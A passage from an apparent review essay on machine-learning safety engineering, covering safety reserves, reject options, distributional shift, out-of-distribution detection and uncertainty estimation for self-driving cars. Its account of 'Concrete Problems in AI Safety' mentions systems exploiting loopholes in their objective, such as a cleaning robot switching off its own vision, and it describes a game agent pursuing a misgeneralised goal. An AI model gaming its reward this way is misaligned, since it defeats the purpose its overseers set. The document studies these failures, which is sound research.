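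Developers also have to know which features to drop. Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, studied the smallest set of features that makes all the others redundant, which includes effects as well as causes. In simulated data where they knew this set, using only those features cut prediction error by a median of 2 to 35 percent, depending on the kind of model. When algorithms had to infer the set from the data, the result rarely beat using every feature. Omitting a needed feature hurt prediction more than keeping a useless one, and in their linear analysis more data did not fix the omission. The training and test data followed the same distribution, so the study does not cover the shifts that Varshney feared. Still, the risk of dropping a needed feature makes it easier to justify removing a known shortcut, such as IBM's contract terms,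 than removing everything that is not a proven cause.

### Reserves for the worst case

Besides the safety factor, which is the ratio of two loads, mechanical engineers use a safety margin, which is the difference between them. Varshney looked for equivalents in machine learning. He let θ stand for whatever the developers do not know about the conditions of use, such as the proportion of patients who are ill. A model that misses 10 percent of ill patients and wrongly flags 2 percent of healthy ones makes errors on 2.1 percent of patients if 1 percent are ill, and on 3.6 percent if 20 percent are.

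Let R(h, θ) be the risk of model h under condition θ, and R\*(θ) the risk of the best model that developers could have built had they known θ. The equivalents of the factor and the margin are

worst ratio = max over θ of R(h, θ) / R\*(θ)

worst difference = max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R\*(θ)]

Developers choose the model that makes one of these as small as possible, or keep it below a limit. Statisticians call this a minimax approach, because it minimises a maximum. The two versions can disagree:

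| | Risk in condition one | Risk in condition two | Worst ratio | Worst difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable | 1% | 4% | | |
| Model A | 1% | 6% | 1.5 | 2 points |
| Model B | 2% | 4% | 2 | 1 point |

Model A is better by the ratio and model B by the difference. Varshney gives no rule for choosing between them. If every error does the same harm, the difference is easier to defend, because among 10,000 patients model A could make 200 more errors than necessary and model B only 100. The ratio gives great weight to easy conditions, where the best model makes almost no errors and a handful of extra ones can produce a very large ratio.

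Both formulas measure how far a model is from the best achievable one, whereas a bridge's safety factor measures how far the bridge is from collapse. If the best possible pedestrian detector misses 30 percent of people in fog, one that misses 33 percent has a ratio of only 1.1 but is far too dangerous to use. The formulas also protect only against the conditions that developers include in θ, but Hansson valued safety factors partly because they guard against failures nobody has thought of.

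A method called anchor regression comes closer to the original idea. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, applied it to records of 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases. Ordinary regression minimises the sum of the squared errors. Anchor regression adds a penalty for each database:

penalty = (γ − 1) × n × m²

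Here n is the number of observations in the database and m is the model's average error on them. A model whose predictions are too high in one hospital and too low in another therefore receives an extra penalty, even if the errors cancel out overall. When γ = 1, there is no penalty. For linear models, a larger γ guards against new hospitals that differ in the same ways as the training hospitals but by more, much as a safety factor allows for loads greater than expected.

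The researchers kept three unusual databases, including one from a Chinese children's hospital, out of the main training data. The penalty improved predictions most for the hospitals least like those in the training data, which is consistent with the finding that causal methods need a large shift to be useful. However, the theoretical guarantee does not extend to the tree-based version they also developed, and the reserve does not protect against kinds of difference that no training hospital shows. Once a hospital had enough records of its own, the external data added nothing.

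Varshney also applied the idea of a reserve to fairness. He divided the risk of harm to a protected group, defined by a feature such as race or gender, by the risk of harm to everyone else. In January 2016 he required this ratio to be at least 4/5. The 2017 revision changed the limit to at most 5/4, and only this version fits the stated aim that protected groups should not suffer much more harm than others. Under the 2016 rule, a lender that wrongly refused 10 percent of a protected group and 2 percent of other applicants would pass with a ratio of 5, while a lender that wrongly refused 1 percent of the group and 2 percent of other applicants would fail. The 4/5 figure comes from a rule about favourable outcomes, such as being hired, where a minimum makes sense.

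Another problem with the corrected formula is that it adds up the harm over each group instead of averaging it per person. If a protected group makes up 10 percent of applicants, a limit of 5/4 on the totals would allow its members to suffer up to 11.25 times as much harm per person as other applicants. Dividing each total by the size of the group fixes this.

The loans for solar panels in rural India show why such a constraint is useful. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that deleting surnames, which had introduced unfairness, does not ensure fairness because other features may be correlated with them. An applicant's village or occupation, for instance, might reveal much the same thing. They found that a safety margin on the model's accuracy for each group made the system fairer, because it applies to the results regardless of which feature carries the information.

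### Declining to answer

Varshney and Alemzadeh's example of safe fail is the reject option. When a model cannot make a reliable prediction, it makes none, and usually a person examines the case instead. Developers usually base this decision on the case's distance from the decision boundary, which separates the cases the model assigns to one class from those it assigns to the other.

Suppose a model classifies growths as malignant or benign by their diameter d in millimetres, and all its training examples measured between 5 and 25. After training it estimates the probability of malignancy as

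p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d − 15)/2))

The boundary lies at 15 millimetres, where p is one half. A growth of 17 millimetres gets a probability of 73 percent, so a cautious developer would send it to a doctor. This is sensible, because many training examples were about that size and some were benign. A growth of 60 millimetres gets a probability above 99.9999 percent, so the model classifies it without a doctor's review. No training example was near that size. The probability is so high only because the developers chose a formula that keeps rising, and the growth might be a harmless cyst or the scanner's scale might be wrong. Varshney and Alemzadeh write that distance from the boundary is "fairly meaningless" in regions so far from the training data. They recommend that a person examine rare combinations of features, whatever the model's score.

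This is how the IBM team treated the long-unpromoted employee in Australia. Checking each feature separately might have missed the case, since other employees may have worked in Australia and others may have waited as long for a promotion. The combination made it unique. With hundreds of features, almost every case is unusual in some combination, so developers have to decide which combinations matter.

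The value of the reject option also depends on how well people handle the rejected cases. Suppose a model rejects 500 cases and would have made errors on 20 percent of them, or 100. The option prevents 50 errors if the people who examine those cases get 10 percent wrong, but adds 25 if they get 25 percent wrong because the cases are hard. Varshney and Alemzadeh give no figures for how well people do. Hendershot's order ranks measures that depend on people as usually the least reliable, but this is only indirect evidence because the order does not come from studies of people reviewing a model's rejections.

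People may do better on rejected cases that are unlike anything in the training data than on those near the decision boundary. Near the boundary, the classes overlap, and a doctor who sees only the same measurements as the model cannot separate them either. For an unfamiliar case, a doctor can draw on general knowledge that the model lacks. Human review may therefore help most with the cases that the usual trigger misses.

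Review also takes time, so it can work for a loan application that can wait a day but not for a car that has to react within milliseconds. For systems that must react this quickly, Varshney and Alemzadeh accept only measures that stop the operation in a reasonable manner, like a dead man's switch. Designers of self-driving cars have considered switching to a backup system or returning control to the driver.

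### Guidance and open data

Procedural safeguards work outside the model. The people who operate a machine-learning system are often not specialists, and they can cause harm by choosing the wrong training data or testing the model badly. Varshney suggested that software should guide and warn them. For example, a program could warn a user whose test set contains cases that also appear in the training set.

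Varshney also recommended open-source code, which anyone can inspect for hazards, and open data, because a model's behaviour depends on its data as much as on its code. Opening the data works for some government records but is much harder for a company's personnel files or for loan applications that reveal caste, and Varshney himself counted the disclosure of private data as a safety issue. Engineers have to assess a safeguard together with any new hazard it creates. Hendershot describes the same difficulty with air bags, which protected people in serious collisions but injured and even killed some small passengers in milder ones.

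### Surgical robots

Varshney and Alemzadeh applied all four strategies to robotic surgery. Usually, a surgeon sits at a console and the robot converts the surgeon's hand movements into precise movements of small instruments inside the patient. Researchers were training models to tie knots and suture on their own. The training data mostly came from well-trained surgeons performing a few elementary tasks, so it left out much of what happens in a real operation. Complications also depend on the surgeon's experience, the type of surgery and the patient's medical history.

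As a procedural safeguard, Varshney and Alemzadeh propose simulating rare hazards, such as noisy sensors or wrong commands from a novice, and measuring how often the learning algorithm makes a safe decision. The simulations also show where a surgical robot needs a way to fail safely, which may mean restarting the system, switching to ordinary surgery or postponing the operation. Robots already had such mechanisms, but incidents continued, often because an instrument malfunction combined with the surgeon's actions and the patient's condition. As a safety reserve, they cite planning methods that allow for uncertainty about the task when choosing the robot's setup before an operation.

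Their example of inherently safe design is less convincing. A robot can compute a plan for a line of stitches, but tissue moves during surgery, so someone has to track the plan and update it. They class this supervision as examining a readable model. Although the plan is easy to read, the patient's safety depends on a surgeon noticing in time that the tissue has moved, which is a procedural measure on Hendershot's scale.

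## Robustness to distributional change in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues) came out in June 2016, five months after Varshney's first paper. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper is about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend, and it lists five research problems. A system may do unwanted damage while pursuing its goal, exploit loopholes in its objective, go wrong because people can check its work only occasionally, or take dangerous actions while it explores. The fifth problem is distributional shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on.

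### Performing well and recognising failure

A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does very badly on noisy ones, yet it often reports high confidence in its wrong answers. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes this failure, which some of its authors had seen in their own systems. Confident errors, such as a wrong diagnosis that a model reports as certain, can go unchecked. A learned system running a power grid might wrongly detect a power shortage in a region and overload the lines. A safety check can also fail this way if it relies on a learned component, such as a robot's vision confirming that its route is clear.

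Amodei and colleagues write p₀ for the distribution of the training data and p\* for the distribution in use. Developers have many labelled examples from p₀ but few or none from p\*. They want a model that

- often performs well on p\*, and
- knows when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person.

The goal is loosely worded. It gives no figure for "often", which a car manufacturer would need before selling anything.

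### Importance weighting

The statisticians' method for covariate shift, which gives extra weight to some training examples, assumes that the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for any given input does not:

p₀(y | x) = p\*(y | x)

The weight of an example is the ratio of how common its input is in use to how common it is in training:

w(x) = p\*(x) / p₀(x)

Suppose a hospital tests a model on patients of whom 90 percent are under 60. The model makes errors on 1 percent of these patients and on 10 percent of the older ones, or 1.9 percent overall. At a second hospital, only 30 percent of patients are under 60. The weights are 0.3/0.9, or one third, for younger patients and 0.7/0.1, or 7, for older ones. The weighted error is

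0.9 × ⅓ × 1% + 0.1 × 7 × 10% = 7.3%

This is the error rate the second hospital should expect, and its doctors did not have to label any cases. Developers can use the same weights to retrain the model for that hospital.

The estimate is less precise than the number of cases suggests, because a few older patients carry most of the weight. By a standard rule of thumb, the 1,000 weighted cases give about as much precision as 200 unweighted ones. If only 1 percent of the first hospital's patients had been older, they would give about as much as 20. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" warns that the variance can be very large or even infinite unless p₀ and p\* are close.

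The paper's more serious objection is that nobody can test the assumption behind the method, because developers don't have the right answers for the cases the model meets in use. Suppose a certain shadow on a chest X-ray usually means a tumour at the first hospital but an old tuberculosis scar at the second. The images could look the same at both, so comparing them would not reveal the difference, and the model would go on reporting tumours.

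Another approach is to assume that the chosen family of models includes the true relationship. One model is then best under both distributions, and the only remaining error comes from limited data. The straight line fitted to braking distances shows what happens when this assumption is false. Very flexible families, such as large neural networks, are more likely to include the true relationship, but finite data can only identify relationships up to some level of complexity.

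### Weaker assumptions

Developers can also assume that the proportions of the answers change while something else stays fixed, such as the distribution of inputs for each answer. This assumption is easier to test. Suppose a blood test is positive for 90 percent of ill patients and 5 percent of healthy ones. If those rates also hold at a new clinic, between 5 and 90 percent of its results must be positive. A rate of 22 percent would imply that 20 percent of its patients are ill, while 3 percent would show that the assumption was false before anyone had diagnosed a patient. However, these methods need a model of how the inputs arise, and they can do very badly when that model is wrong.

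Partially specified models avoid describing everything. For example, developers might assume only that

y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + v

where the noise v averages zero for every input x. They assume nothing else about the noise. This is enough to find the weights, and those weights minimise the squared error even if the distribution of x changes. Economists had developed many such methods. The guarantee still requires the relationship to be linear, and Amodei and colleagues were unsure whether the approach could handle complex tasks without making overly cautious predictions.

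A more modest aim is to estimate how often a model is wrong without correcting it. This could work even under an extreme shift, because the method would only have to report that the error is large. One version compares several models. Suppose three models look for tumours, each does better than chance, and their errors are independent. On unlabelled images, models 1 and 2 agree 74 percent of the time, 1 and 3 agree 66 percent, and 2 and 3 agree 62 percent. Let a be twice a model's accuracy minus one. Two models then agree at a rate of (1 + a₁a₂)/2, so the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and

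a₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

This makes a₁ equal to 0.8 and the first model's accuracy 90 percent. The same calculation gives 80 and 70 percent for the others. But it assumes that the models make errors independently. If a new scanner made all three models commit the same errors, they would always agree, and the formula would put their accuracy at 100 percent.

Developers can also train a model on data from several distributions, hoping that if it performs well on all of them, it will perform well on a new one. One of the paper's authors had found this worked for speech recognition. Amodei and colleagues recommend testing such a model on data very different from any of its training sets, and they think it would still need a way to recognise inputs too unfamiliar to handle.

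### Responses and contracts

When a system detects an unfamiliar situation, it can ask a person. But if its output is complex, such as a whole plan, it may not be clear what to ask, and sometimes there is no time to ask. Control engineers had methods for switching to a cautious course of action, but Amodei and colleagues knew of nobody who had combined them with methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs. A system that acts in its surroundings can also look for more information. For example, a robot that cannot make out a command in a noisy room could move closer to the speaker.

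The paper also borrows the idea of a contract from software design, meaning a statement of what a piece of code will do if certain conditions hold. The implicit contract for most machine-learning systems guarantees good performance only if the training and test distributions are identical. This condition is rare in practice and hard to check, so the paper proposes looking for weaker conditions that are easier to reason about.

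One suggestion in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is reachability analysis, which requires that a known cautious policy can always bring the system back to safety. For a car, this could mean that the learned planner may choose any speed from which the brakes can stop the car within the stretch of road known to be clear. If the car slows by 7 metres per second squared, then 50 metres of clear road allow about 95 kilometres per hour and 20 metres allow about 60, ignoring reaction time. The main attraction of this contract is that it does not depend on training data. But it fails on ice, where braking is weaker, and it requires a correct judgement that the road is clear, which in many cars is made by a learned component.

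### Comparison with Varshney's paper

The two groups seem to have worked separately. None of the 170 references in *Concrete Problems* is to Varshney, Möller or Hansson, and none of the 54 in Varshney and Alemzadeh's 2017 revision is to *Concrete Problems*. Both papers do cite Hidetoshi Shimodaira's 2000 paper on weighting examples under covariate shift.

Varshney doubted that developers would always know enough to calculate the weights for that method, and Amodei and colleagues pointed out that even correct weights do not help if the right answers have changed. Both feared confident errors on unfamiliar inputs, wanted people to handle doubtful cases, and recognised that people are sometimes too slow.

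Varshney's analysis also covers problems that can arise even when p\* equals p₀, such as his cases of the long-unpromoted IBM employee and the clinic with few patients.

Amodei and colleagues had different systems in mind from Varshney. *Concrete Problems* states that systems that only make recommendations to people typically have limited potential to cause harm, compared with systems that control machinery. Varshney's Type A examples in January 2016 were such recommendations, but a wrong one can ruin a person's life if a doctor, lender or judge accepts it. He also counted speech transcription as harmless, although it was the main example of dangerous overconfidence in *Concrete Problems*. A transcription error matters more when the text becomes a command to a machine than when it ends up in a private note.

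Three of the five problems in *Concrete Problems* concern the system's objective, which may be wrong or impractical to check often. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own vision. Varshney also complained that loss functions do not measure harm, but he was worried about errors that do more harm than developers had assumed, not about systems that exploit the gap between loss and harm. The papers are closest on distributional shift, where the objective can be right and the harm comes from what the system has failed to learn.

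The two papers also differed on future harms, though less than it may seem. Varshney and Alemzadeh excluded delayed and hypothetical harms from safety, but their examples were job advertisements and spam filters, and they took no position on whether machine learning would soon surpass human abilities. Amodei and colleagues thought that discussing superintelligent machines could lead to needless speculation, but argued that larger accidents, though hard to estimate, justified a principled approach that would still apply as systems became more powerful.

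Amodei and colleagues concluded that developers could handle many current problems with case-by-case rules, but that fully autonomous systems would need a unified approach. Varshney and Alemzadeh offered strategies to choose from according to the application. They too claimed to provide a "unifying principle", the definition of safety, but a shared definition does not supply the general technical methods that Amodei and colleagues wanted.

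*Concrete Problems* mentions safety engineering briefly, in a passage on researchers who study systems that interact with the physical world. It praises these researchers' formal verification of an aircraft collision-avoidance system but adds that "this work has not focused much on modern machine learning systems". Varshney and Alemzadeh began to fill this gap four months later by discussing surgical robots and cars. Automotive safety researchers later drew on *Concrete Problems*.

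### The limits of software safety engineering

Eight years later, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues at Google DeepMind and other institutions argued in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) that AI developers could not rely on software safety engineering alone. Its methods assume that people have explicitly programmed how a system makes decisions. A neural network learns this from data and stores it in weights that nobody can read, so engineers find it hard to check that the network covers every case, trace an error to one part, or fix the error without causing others. New abilities may also appear unexpectedly during training, although researchers dispute how often this happens.

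This argument is compatible with safety engineering. Gabriel and colleagues cite a survey in which machine-learning researchers thought that two established hazard analysis methods could help in principle, although it was unclear whether anyone had used them in practice. The argument also doesn't count against Varshney, who had borrowed general principles such as reserves and safe failure, not rules for writing code.

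The 2024 work also describes goal misgeneralisation, a kind of failure under distributional shift that *Concrete Problems* had not treated separately. Researchers trained an agent to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it and kept going right. It could still run and jump well, but it was pursuing the wrong goal. This case is difficult for methods that estimate a model's uncertainty, because the coin's position may be the only unfamiliar thing in the game.

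### Detecting shift in 2025 and 2026

Most research on recognising unfamiliar inputs uses a classifier trained on a fixed set of classes. A detector gives each input a score, such as the probability the classifier assigns to its top answer, and flags inputs whose score is too low. Researchers usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95 percent of familiar inputs, then measure how many unfamiliar ones it accepts. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested 14 image classifiers this way. Detectors that relied on the classifier's confidence accepted more than 60 percent of unfamiliar inputs on average.

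Li and colleagues argue that better scores will not solve the problem, because a classifier learns only what separates its own classes. They trained one on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network represented the dogs almost exactly like cats, and a detector that measured distance from the training examples had an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Larger models helped only slowly. Even with a very large model trained on images from across the internet, and with the answers available, the best separation they could find misordered more than 5 percent of pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images in a hard test.

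They also found that measuring epistemic uncertainty does not solve the problem. Such methods typically check how much the models that fit the training data disagree. More training data reduces this disagreement without making an unfamiliar object any more familiar. In one of their experiments, detection got worse as the training set grew. These methods measure uncertainty about which known class is right, which is narrower than the uncertainty in Varshney's definition.

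The paper's criticism applies only partly to the goal set in 2016. Li and colleagues ask whether an input comes from a different distribution, while Amodei and colleagues wanted to know whether the model was performing badly. A model that reads blurred photographs correctly does not need to flag them. But when an input belongs to none of the model's classes, every answer is wrong, and a missed detection is the confident error that Amodei and colleagues feared. The two parts of their goal can also conflict. Training a model to be unsure about a set of unfamiliar images improved detection on most tests but reduced accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10 percent.

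In September 2026, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues published a harder test in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. They looked for labelling errors in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found 655 pictures that belonged to none of the classes, including a tropical fish labelled as an electric ray. Among detectors built on classifiers trained for ImageNet, the best still accepted 64.4 percent of these pictures as familiar, and no combination of model and detector in the study accepted fewer than 51 percent. The pictures had already misled human labellers, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to a typical rate.

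False alarms make the problem worse. If 1 in every 1,000 images is unfamiliar and the detector performs as the 64.4 percent figure implies, then among 100,000 images it would catch about 36 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and wrongly flag 4,995 familiar ones. Only about 1 alarm in 140 would be correct.

*GradPCA* (2025) proves that every detector of unfamiliar inputs does no better than random guessing on some unfamiliar distribution, because any detector accepts some inputs and a new distribution could consist of only those. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that perfect detection is generally impossible when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, though it gives conditions under which a detector can learn the task. Detection may still be useful, because real shifts are not chosen to defeat a detector, but developers have to state which kinds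 of shift a detector is meant to catch.

Detecting distributional change is still necessary with general-purpose models. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), even extremely large models are limited by their training data and can be confidently wrong when conditions change.

A second line of work monitors a deployed model's whole stream of inputs instead of judging them one at a time. The difficulty is that a shift in the inputs may not harm performance. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) tested a tumour classification model on images from two new sites. Images from both sites differed greatly from the original ones, but the model became substantially worse at only one site. The size of the shift was useful as a warning but poorly predicted whether performance would suffer.

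The cause of a shift also matters. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates changes in the population from faults in the data. If the average recorded age of a hospital's patients falls, the hospital may be treating more young people, or a new form may be recording missing ages as zero. The paper reproduces each kind of change on older data with known answers to estimate how well the model is performing now and how much repairing the fault would improve it. Separating the two causes generally improved both estimates, although the faults in the experiments were simulated.

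Other researchers track the harm directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a monitor that raises an alarm only when the model's running risk rises too far above its risk under normal conditions. This ignores harmless shifts, but it can be slow if the running risk averages over every case since deployment. Suppose a model has an error rate of 2 percent on its first 10,000 cases, the rate then jumps to 10 percent, and the alarm sounds when the average passes 3 percent. The model would handle more than 1,400 further cases before the alarm and get about 143 of them wrong. Detection also has to run fast enough for the system it protects, so *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), which studies drones for uses such as search and rescue, compares three detection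 tools on latency as well as on the shifts they caught.

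## Estimating epistemic uncertainty in self-driving cars

Varshney asked developers to reduce epistemic uncertainty but gave them no way to measure it. Kendall and Gal (2017), two computer scientists at the University of Cambridge, showed in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* how a deep network that interprets images could estimate this uncertainty separately from noise. They opened the paper with the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, which Varshney and Alemzadeh had also discussed.

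### The crash near Williston

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 miles per hour on a highway near Williston, Florida, with its Autopilot system controlling the speed and steering. An oncoming truck turned left across its path. The car hit the side of the trailer and passed underneath, losing its roof. The car's driver died and the truck driver was unhurt, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (NTSB, 2017). Varshney and Alemzadeh mistakenly wrote that the truck driver died.

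The researchers and the investigators also explained the crash differently. Varshney and Alemzadeh had blamed the truck's height and colour. Kendall and Gal wrote that the car's perception system had confused the white trailer with the sky, and that a system able to report high uncertainty would likely have avoided disaster. The NTSB found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path, and that the system did not identify this one. The sun was high and behind the car, and a witness said glare was not a problem. Investigators could not check what the car's camera had captured at the time, because none of the images they recovered from it showed the crash.

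Kendall and Gal took their account from the US road safety regulator's report, *Investigation PE 16-007* (Habib, 2017). The regulator asked a dozen manufacturers about their emergency braking and found that none had designed it for crossing traffic in cars up to model year 2016. It identified no defect in the Tesla.

An uncertainty estimate helps only if the car can act on it. If the Tesla's camera detected an object but could not classify it, the emergency braking could respond only if the radar detected the object too. The car could not rely on its driver either. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds before the crash, but the car's driver neither braked nor steered. The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the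 car driver's inattention, which it traced to overreliance on a system that let him disengage from driving for long periods.

The NTSB asked manufacturers to prevent systems like Autopilot from operating outside the conditions they were designed for. Tesla's manual restricted automatic steering to highways with entry and exit ramps, where no traffic crosses, but the software allowed Autopilot on the highway near Williston, which had ordinary intersections. A car can check many of these conditions with a map and its satellite position, without any estimate from a neural network, but this would not help with a strange object on a road where the system is allowed to operate.

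### Estimating two kinds of uncertainty

Kendall and Gal start from a Bayesian neural network. Each weight has a probability distribution over the values that the training data leave plausible, instead of the single value it has in an ordinary network. The network's prediction is an average over all of these values, which is impossible to calculate exactly for a large network.

Kendall and Gal approximate epistemic uncertainty with dropout, a training technique in which the computer switches off a random share of the network's units at each step. Developers normally stop using dropout after training, but Kendall and Gal keep it on and run the same image through the network 50 times. Different units are switched off each time, so each run gives the answer of a slightly different network. The runs agree when the training data are enough to determine the answer. Otherwise the answers vary, and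 the amount of variation is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

The network estimates aleatoric uncertainty through a second output. Besides its prediction ŷ, for example the distance to an object, it predicts the variance σ² of the noise around that distance. Training minimises

loss = (y − ŷ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

where y is the true distance. Suppose a prediction is off by 4 metres. If the network has claimed a noise variance of 1, the loss is 8. If it has claimed 100, the loss is about 2.4, because the second term penalises excessive doubt. The loss is smallest, at about 1.9, when the claimed variance is 16, the square of the error. The network therefore learns how large its errors tend to be on each kind of input, and nobody has to label the images with their uncertainty. It also learns to give less weight to examples that it expects to be noisy. In their experiments Kendall and Gal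 used a version based on absolute errors, which usually worked better on images.

With T runs, the total variance is approximately

Var(y) ≈ (1/T) Σ ŷₜ² − [(1/T) Σ ŷₜ]² + (1/T) Σ σₜ²

where Σ adds up the results of the runs. The first two terms together are the epistemic part, and the last term is the aleatoric part. Suppose three runs put an obstacle at 40, 42 and 62 metres, each with a noise variance of 4. The mean is 48 metres, the epistemic part is 98.7 and the total is 102.7, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10 metres. If the runs had given 47, 48 and 49 metres, the mean would still be 48, but the epistemic part would be only 0.7 and the standard deviation about 2 metres. A car that received only the mean would treat the two cases alike.

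### Accuracy, cost and more data

Kendall and Gal tested the method on segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as road or tree, and on depth estimation, in which it predicts the distance to the surface shown in each pixel. For segmentation, they used CamVid, which has 367 training and 233 test images of street scenes, and NYUv2, which has 1,449 images of indoor scenes. They scored each class by the overlap between its predicted and true areas, as a percentage of the area the two cover together. The depth datasets included Make3D, which has 400 training and 134 test images with depths measured by a laser scanner.

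| | CamVid overlap | NYUv2 overlap | Make3D relative error | Make3D root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 67.1 | 36.5 | 0.167 | 3.92 |
| With aleatoric uncertainty | 67.4 | 37.1 | 0.149 | 3.93 |
| With epistemic uncertainty | 67.2 | 36.7 | 0.162 | 3.87 |
| With both | 67.5 | 37.3 | 0.149 | 4.08 |

Higher is better for the two overlap scores, and lower is better for the two errors. The gains in segmentation were small, and most came from modelling noise. On Make3D the combined model had a lower relative error than the ordinary network but a higher root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to the large mistakes that a safety engineer may care about most. The uncertainty estimates also tracked errors, which matters more for safety than the gains in accuracy. The networks became more accurate when Kendall and Gal excluded the pixels with the highest uncertainty.

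Kendall and Gal's main network took 150 milliseconds to process one image on a graphics processor. Predicting the noise added almost no time, but estimating epistemic uncertainty with 50 dropout runs often made the network 50 times slower, or 7.5 seconds per image. At the Tesla's speed, a car covers about 250 metres in that time. Networks that use dropout only in their last few layers avoid most of this delay, since the earlier layers need to run only once. Kendall and Gal wrote that real-time Bayesian tools could have averted the Tesla crash, but they left a real-time method for epistemic uncertainty to future research.

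Kendall and Gal also tested whether more training data reduces only epistemic uncertainty. They trained the depth network on a quarter, half and all of the Make3D images. Average epistemic variance on the test images fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while aleatoric variance stayed near 0.5. In segmentation, training on all of CamVid instead of a quarter of it cut the epistemic estimate by about 30 percent. The aleatoric estimate showed no clear trend, going from 0.106 to 0.156 to 0.111 as the training data increased.

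### From perception to planning

Kendall and Gal joined five Cambridge colleagues to apply the idea to a whole car. *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) has a title similar to that of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which it cites on the difficulty of specifying metrics and loss functions without unintended consequences. It discusses safety, explaining the car's decisions to its passengers, and complying with passengers' wishes and the law. Its safety argument is that errors pass from one component to the next. A perception component identifies what surrounds the car, a prediction component works out how those things will move, and a decision component chooses what to do. If perception passes on only its best guess, the later components cannot account for its uncertainty.

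In their example, a self-driving car approaches an intersection where an oncoming car is about to turn across its path. Perception detects the other car but misses its flashing indicator. Some invented numbers show what happens next. Suppose that perception gives a 30 percent probability that the indicator is on. A signalling car turns 90 percent of the time and any other car 2 percent of the time. If perception reports only its best guess, "not signalling", the predicted chance of a turn is 2 percent. If it reports the probability, the chance is

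0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 2% = 28.4%

Suppose a planner assigns a loss of 100 units to a collision and 5 to slowing down. If it receives a 2% probability of collision, it calculates an expected loss of 2 from driving on and does not slow down. If the same perception error comes with a 28.4% probability, the expected loss is 28.4 and the planner brakes.

McAllister and colleagues wanted every component to accept probabilities as well as produce them. Roboticists had long built systems with probabilistic outputs, but McAllister and colleagues knew of no work on prediction from uncertain inputs. They suggested weighting each tracked object by the probability that it exists and spreading it over the places where it might be. The planner could then choose actions that reduce uncertainty, such as moving to get a better view.

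The team did not build or test the complete system, and they list several obstacles. Passing along a set of samples, like the 50 dropout runs, is too slow for many real-time uses. A laser scanner with a range of 100 metres gives a car travelling at 30 metres per second only about 3.3 seconds' warning. The approximations can also understate the uncertainty, and nobody knew how errors from several approximate components would accumulate. Predictions made separately from the car's own decisions soon become useless, because in 3 to 10 seconds the other cars might be almost anywhere on the road. The team therefore suggests predicting other drivers' actions at the same time as choosing the car's own.

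McAllister and colleagues also recommend training all the components jointly, so that the perception component learns to give more weight to the vehicle ahead than to the clouds. They acknowledge that developers often keep components separate to make testing easier, so joint training could improve the car's driving but make the car harder to certify. They propose that the network also produce readable outputs at each stage, such as a depth map, for engineers to inspect. *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control* (2018) takes joint training further, proposing a Bayesian neural network that controls a car end to end and uses dropout to estimate uncertainty.

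The team would judge each component by its effect on the finished car, so missing an object matters more than drawing its edges imprecisely. They also reject judging a steering system by how closely it matches a human driver's steering angle, since the aim is to drive more safely than people do. The probability of collision can't be the only measure either, because minimising it alone would produce a car that never moves.

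### Unfamiliar scenes

Both Cambridge papers rely on epistemic uncertainty being high when a scene is unlike the training data. Kendall and Gal tested this by showing their networks images from another dataset. The segmentation network, trained on street scenes, estimated epistemic uncertainty at 1.36 on other street scenes and 11.8 on indoor ones. The depth network's estimate rose less, from 2.78 to 4.87.

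These averages leave room for doubt. When Kendall and Gal enlarged the depth network's training set from a quarter of Make3D to all of it, its epistemic variance on the indoor images fell from 15.0 to 4.87, although none of the added images came from the indoor collection. That was lower than the quarter-trained network's variance on familiar images, 7.73. An engineer who had set an alarm threshold of 7 for the first network would have to reset it after every round of training. In the segmentation test, by contrast, extra street scenes slightly raised the estimate for indoor images. In Li and colleagues' later experiment with image classifiers, detection got worse as the training set grew, which suggests that the depth result was not an isolated case.

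An average also does not show how many individual images would trigger an alarm. If some indoor images had lower uncertainty scores than many street scenes, a car would either miss those indoor images or stop constantly on ordinary roads, depending on the alarm threshold.

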